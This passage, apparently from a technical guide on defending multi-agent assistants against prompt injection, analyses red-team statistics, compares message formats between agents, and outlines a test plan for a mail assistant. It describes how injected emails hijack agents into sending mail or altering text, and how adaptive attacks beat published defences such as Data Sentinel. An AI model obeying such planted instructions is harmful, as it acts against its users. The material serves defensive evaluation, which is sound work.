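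It's possible to work out the lowest success rate to expect from a rerun. Let *p* be the chance that a particular attack succeeds in one run, and let E be the average over all 22,899 attacks. An attack enters the pool with probability *p*, so the expected success rate of the pool on a second run is:

E[*p*²] / E[*p*] ≥ E[*p*] ≈ 2.83%

The inequality holds because the average of squares is never less than the square of the average. In the extreme case, every attack has the same 2.83% chance of success, and a rerun would produce about 18 successes. The two-agent version without JSON allowed only 2, so separating the agents very probably helped even in that case. The single agent with JSON allowed 92. If JSON had no effect there, the rerun rate would have to be about 14%, which is possible but far below the rates Dziemian and colleagues found for similar models.

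More importantly, the JSON-only version has no messages between agents. Its one agent reads the raw email and has the sending tool, so it can obey the injection before it writes any JSON. The 14.18% therefore measures what happens when a developer asks an exposed agent for a structured summary. That agent did worst in the profit forecast scenario, where 28.3% of the attacks succeeded. Both two-agent versions stopped all 173 attacks in that scenario.

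Cheng and Tsao also convert their results into rates for the full set of attacks, which gives 0.40% for JSON alone and 0.009% for two agents. This relies on the untested assumption that the 22,250 attacks that failed once against the undefended agent would also fail against the defended ones.

### Two successes against none

The experiment's only evidence about JSON between agents is the comparison between the two-agent versions, where 2 attacks succeeded without JSON and 0 with it. If the format made no difference, each success would be equally likely in either version, and both would occur in the version without JSON a quarter of the time. Five successes without JSON and none with it would be more convincing, since chance would produce that result only about 3% of the time. At a rate of 0.31%, getting five successes would take around 1,600 attacks.

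The full version's perfect record also has a margin of error. As *AgentSentry* (2026) puts it, "Zero observed attacks do not establish a zero population attack rate." If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% for 649 attempts gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/649) ≈ 0.46%

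A system that falls to about one attack in 200 could therefore pass this test. A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of attempts, which works well unless that number is small:

| Attempts without a success | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 45 | 6.4% |
| 173 | 1.7% |
| 649 | 0.46% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The 95% confidence interval for the two-agent version without JSON runs from about 0.04% to 1.1%, so the two versions could easily have the same true rate.

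These limits assume independent attempts, but competitors reuse attacks that work. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical successful attacks, all from one participant, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. If the 649 attacks amount to only 100 different ideas, the limit rises to about 3%. The limit also doesn't cover kinds of attack that are missing from the pool.

### Other comparisons of format

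In *ToolHazard*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed only the format of the data an agent received from its tools. Injections succeeded substantially more often in free-form text than in the structured formats JSON and YAML. The researchers suggest that explicit boundaries help a model treat text as data. They tested tool results read by a single agent, so the finding is relevant to the Reader's input but not directly to messages between agents.

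*ToolHazard* also shows that an attack's success depends heavily on its wording. With GPT-5, the least effective of six styles succeeded 1.18% of the time and the most effective 59.14%. A format that looks safe when tested against one style could therefore fail against another.

Web pages show a similar pattern. In 5,200 runs, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found that models were more likely to follow planted instructions when software had reduced a page to plain text. However, the original HTML was much longer and exceeded some models' context windows, so those runs failed before the model produced a usable answer. These failures lower the attack success rate for HTML even though the model is no more resistant.

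Paul and Nandy tested schema checks between agents by putting a filter at every boundary in their six-agent system. The filter checked each message against a schema, used a classifier to look for instructions, and limited the message's length. Injections through tool outputs fell from 43% to 9.5%, but injections between agents stayed at 31%. The unchanged rate is hard to explain, which weakens it as evidence against schemas. One of the four attacks between agents works by overwhelming the receiver with text, so the length limit alone should have lowered the average. The filter may not have acted on those messages as the paper describes.

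The advantage Mou and colleagues found for JSON may also not hold against attackers who imitate the structure, as Choi and colleagues did with forged records.

### A schema with a built-in challenge

A stricter schema can test whether a model is still following its instructions. sibyllinesoft's *Sigil*, a benchmark from February 2026, includes a random value called a nonce in each request. The model must return the nonce in a JSON object, along with a fingerprint consistent with the rest of the reply. If an injection makes the model abandon its instructions, the reply will probably break one of these rules, and a program can reject it without evaluating what the text says.

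The benchmark has 45 payloads, five in each of nine categories, and developers can run it on models from several companies. It compares the strict schema with no protection and with simpler challenges, such as repeating a random token. This can show how often known injections disrupt the format, but not how much harm the schema prevents, because the default setup runs Claude Code without tool privileges, so no attack can cause an action. Only five payloads imitate attacks that pass from one agent to another, and stopping all five would still be compatible with a true attack success rate of 45%.

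A hijacked model can also do what the attacker wants and still return the nonce. In the mail assistant, a Reader that copies Halden's planted sentence into `note` is still following its instructions, so it would pass the challenge.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, broke a related defence called Data Sentinel. It asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text if the key is missing from the reply. The researchers used reinforcement learning to find injections that passed this check and made the protected model perform a different task, which it did with over 80% accuracy. Their example redefined the task without changing the structure of the output. They didn't test *Sigil*, but this kind of attack is an obvious one to try against it.

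### A test for the mail assistant

A designer could measure the effects of tools and message formats separately by building six versions of the mail assistant, each with an orchestrator, a Reader and a Sender. In three versions, the Reader can only read and the Sender can only send. In the other three, both workers have all the mail tools. Within each group, the agents exchange prose in one version, the original JSON objects with free-text fields in another, and the redesigned objects with closed types in the third.

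The test could then proceed like this:

1. **Keep everything else the same.** This includes the models, the instructions and the position of the attack. Mou and colleagues found that injections worked better when the agent met them early in a task and when they came last in a tool's output. The message's role matters too. In *LivePI* (2026), injections in group chats succeeded on every model, and the software had passed those chats to the model as messages from the user.

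2. **Include tasks that need an email.** "Which suppliers are late?" gives the Sender nothing to do. "Tell Julie which suppliers are late" gives it a legitimate reason to use its tool. A question about broken equipment would show what closed fields cost when the answer is in the supplier's own words.

3. **Choose the attacks before measuring anything.** If the designer keeps only attacks that beat one version, that version has to run again on the chosen attacks, and the new result is its baseline. Running each attack several times also shows which ones work reliably.

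4. **Record each stage separately.** A single success rate hides where an attack stopped.

5. **Compare the versions attack by attack.** With the tools held constant, prose against JSON shows the effect of the format, and JSON against closed types shows the effect of restricting the fields. The results should include a confidence interval, especially when a version has no successful attacks.

For the fourth step, the designer could keep these records for every run:

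| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Exposure | Whether the Reader opened the hostile email |
| Leakage | Whether the planted text, or a paraphrase of it, reached another model |
| False value | Whether a closed field differed from the correct answer |
| Hijacked decision | Whether the orchestrator requested a call that the user's task didn't need |
| Harmful action | Whether a tool sent mail to the wrong person or changed something else |
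| Harmful text | Whether Julie's email contained the attacker's claim or instruction |
| Utility | Whether Julie received a correct and complete report |
| Failure | Whether the run crashed, timed out or ran out of space |

Exposure needs its own row because an agent that never read an injection can appear to have resisted it. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded 60% of the time when injected at the first step and never when injected at the fourth or fifth. The agent was limited to five turns, so some runs may have ended before it reached the later injections.

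To detect leakage, the designer can put a different random marker in each hostile email and search the messages for it. A person or another model still has to check for paraphrases, because they may not include the marker. Closed types can't carry the injected sentence, so checking for false values matters more in the versions that use them.

If a test recorded only which tool the agent called and who received the email, attacks that changed the email's text would be wrongly recorded as failed. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) separates structured effects, such as a different tool or recipient, from free-form effects in text the agent writes. In its office environment, 17 of 28 cases were free-form.

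Utility matters because a system can block attacks in ways that also keep the agent from completing its tasks. One variant of the *AgentSentry* defence blocked suspicious runs. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 55.36% of tasks under attack, fewer than it did with no defence. Jacob and colleagues' first bug-fixing agent had the same problem when it used closed types.

### Attacks designed for the defence

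The LLMail-Inject participants wrote their emails for a single assistant. None of them tried to get a sentence through a reader's summary and into an actor's list of action items, and Cheng and Tsao acknowledge that they didn't test such attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues designed their attack on the Notification agent to pass between agents, and its results suggest that this omission matters.

An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and changes the attack in response. Nasr and colleagues describe a loop in which a program or person proposes an injection, runs it against the defended system, scores the result and uses the best attempts to write the next ones. They tried this on 12 published defences. The original papers for most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

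Two of these defences emphasise the user's task in the prompt, by marking trusted text or repeating the request after the untrusted data. Standard attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% with standard attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. In a selected group of scenarios, an automated search found successful attacks for 69%, while the human participants together found them for all.

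All 12 defences rely on a model to resist or detect an attack. None removes tools from an agent or restricts its messages to closed types, so these results don't show that such measures would fail. The results do suggest that JSON with free-text fields may fail, because its protection also depends on the receiving model treating the text in those fields as data.

In a competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026, 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Participants could see the conversation and the exact action they had to trigger. They usually also had to keep the agent's final reply from revealing the attack. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

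An attack success rate per attempt can make a model look safer than it is. Only 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, but at least one attack succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios counted in the results. Successes also rose roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

Attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of the attacks that succeeded against the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Testing with attacks written for weak models, such as Phi-3-medium, will therefore tend to underestimate the risk to a stronger model. Cheng and Tsao's selection partly corrects for this because it kept only attacks that also worked on gpt-5-mini.

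For the mail assistant, attackers should see the result and task objects after each attempt and get the same number of attempts against each of the six versions. The number of attempts before the first success is also worth recording. In the main phase of LLMail-Inject, teams that succeeded averaged 89 failed submissions before getting past a text classifier and 506 before getting past a language model judge. Designers who can't hire attackers could start with generated attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks from a list of successful techniques. Without further refinement, 18% succeeded against GPT-5.4 mini and 2% against GPT-5.2.

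### How well current models resist

Developers now publish injection tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The Decoder reports that no attacks succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5, 2.8% against Fable 5 and 5.5% against the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since introduced Mythos 5.2, whose system card Mowshowitz reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

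TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, attacks typed directly into the chat rarely worked on GPT-5.6, but attacks through tools and outside content worked more often. The mail assistant faces attacks through tools and outside content.

The success rate of injection can depend heavily on the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat compared two tests of Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, it reached 57.1%.

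Gpt-5-mini shows the same sensitivity. In Cheng and Tsao's test, 2.83% of attacks succeeded against it, but Abdelnabi and colleagues report 47% when they replayed attacks from the same competition. The choice of attacks probably explains part of the gap. Cheng and Tsao started from 41,173 "successes", which is close to the number of main-phase submissions that made the assistant call its email tool at all, even with the wrong recipient or text. The surrounding software can matter too. When Abdelnabi and colleagues moved their attacks from an email assistant to a coding agent, the success rate against GPT-4o fell from 58% to 37%.

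The effect of a message format is harder to measure on a model that resists most attacks. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time with prose, and JSON halves that rate. A designer would need about 2,300 attacks on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing a less resistant model alongside the intended one would produce more successful attacks to compare, but the effect might differ between the two models.

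### Starting with a hijacked Reader

The designer can also skip hijacking the Reader and replace it with a component the attacker controls, much as Safin and colleagues replaced their Validator with a routine that approved everything. In the JSON version with free text, the attacker would write the `note` directly. This test shows how the orchestrator and the Sender behave once the Reader has failed, however rarely that happens.

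With closed types, a program can test every result the Reader could return. The redesigned object allows 8,688 combinations of the fields the Reader controls. If ordinary code handles the results, as it does when the orchestrator plans first, the program can run each combination once and check that no email goes to anyone except Julie and that no order exceeds the user's limits. This test covers every combination, so it needs no confidence interval. If a model reads the results instead, its answers can vary, so each combination needs several runs.

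Three suppliers together allow about 656 billion combinations, too many to run. But if the code handles each supplier separately, the designer can test one supplier at a time. The program will also find every combination that leaves Halden off Julie's list when its delivery is late, and the designer can use those to test the check against the warehouse log.
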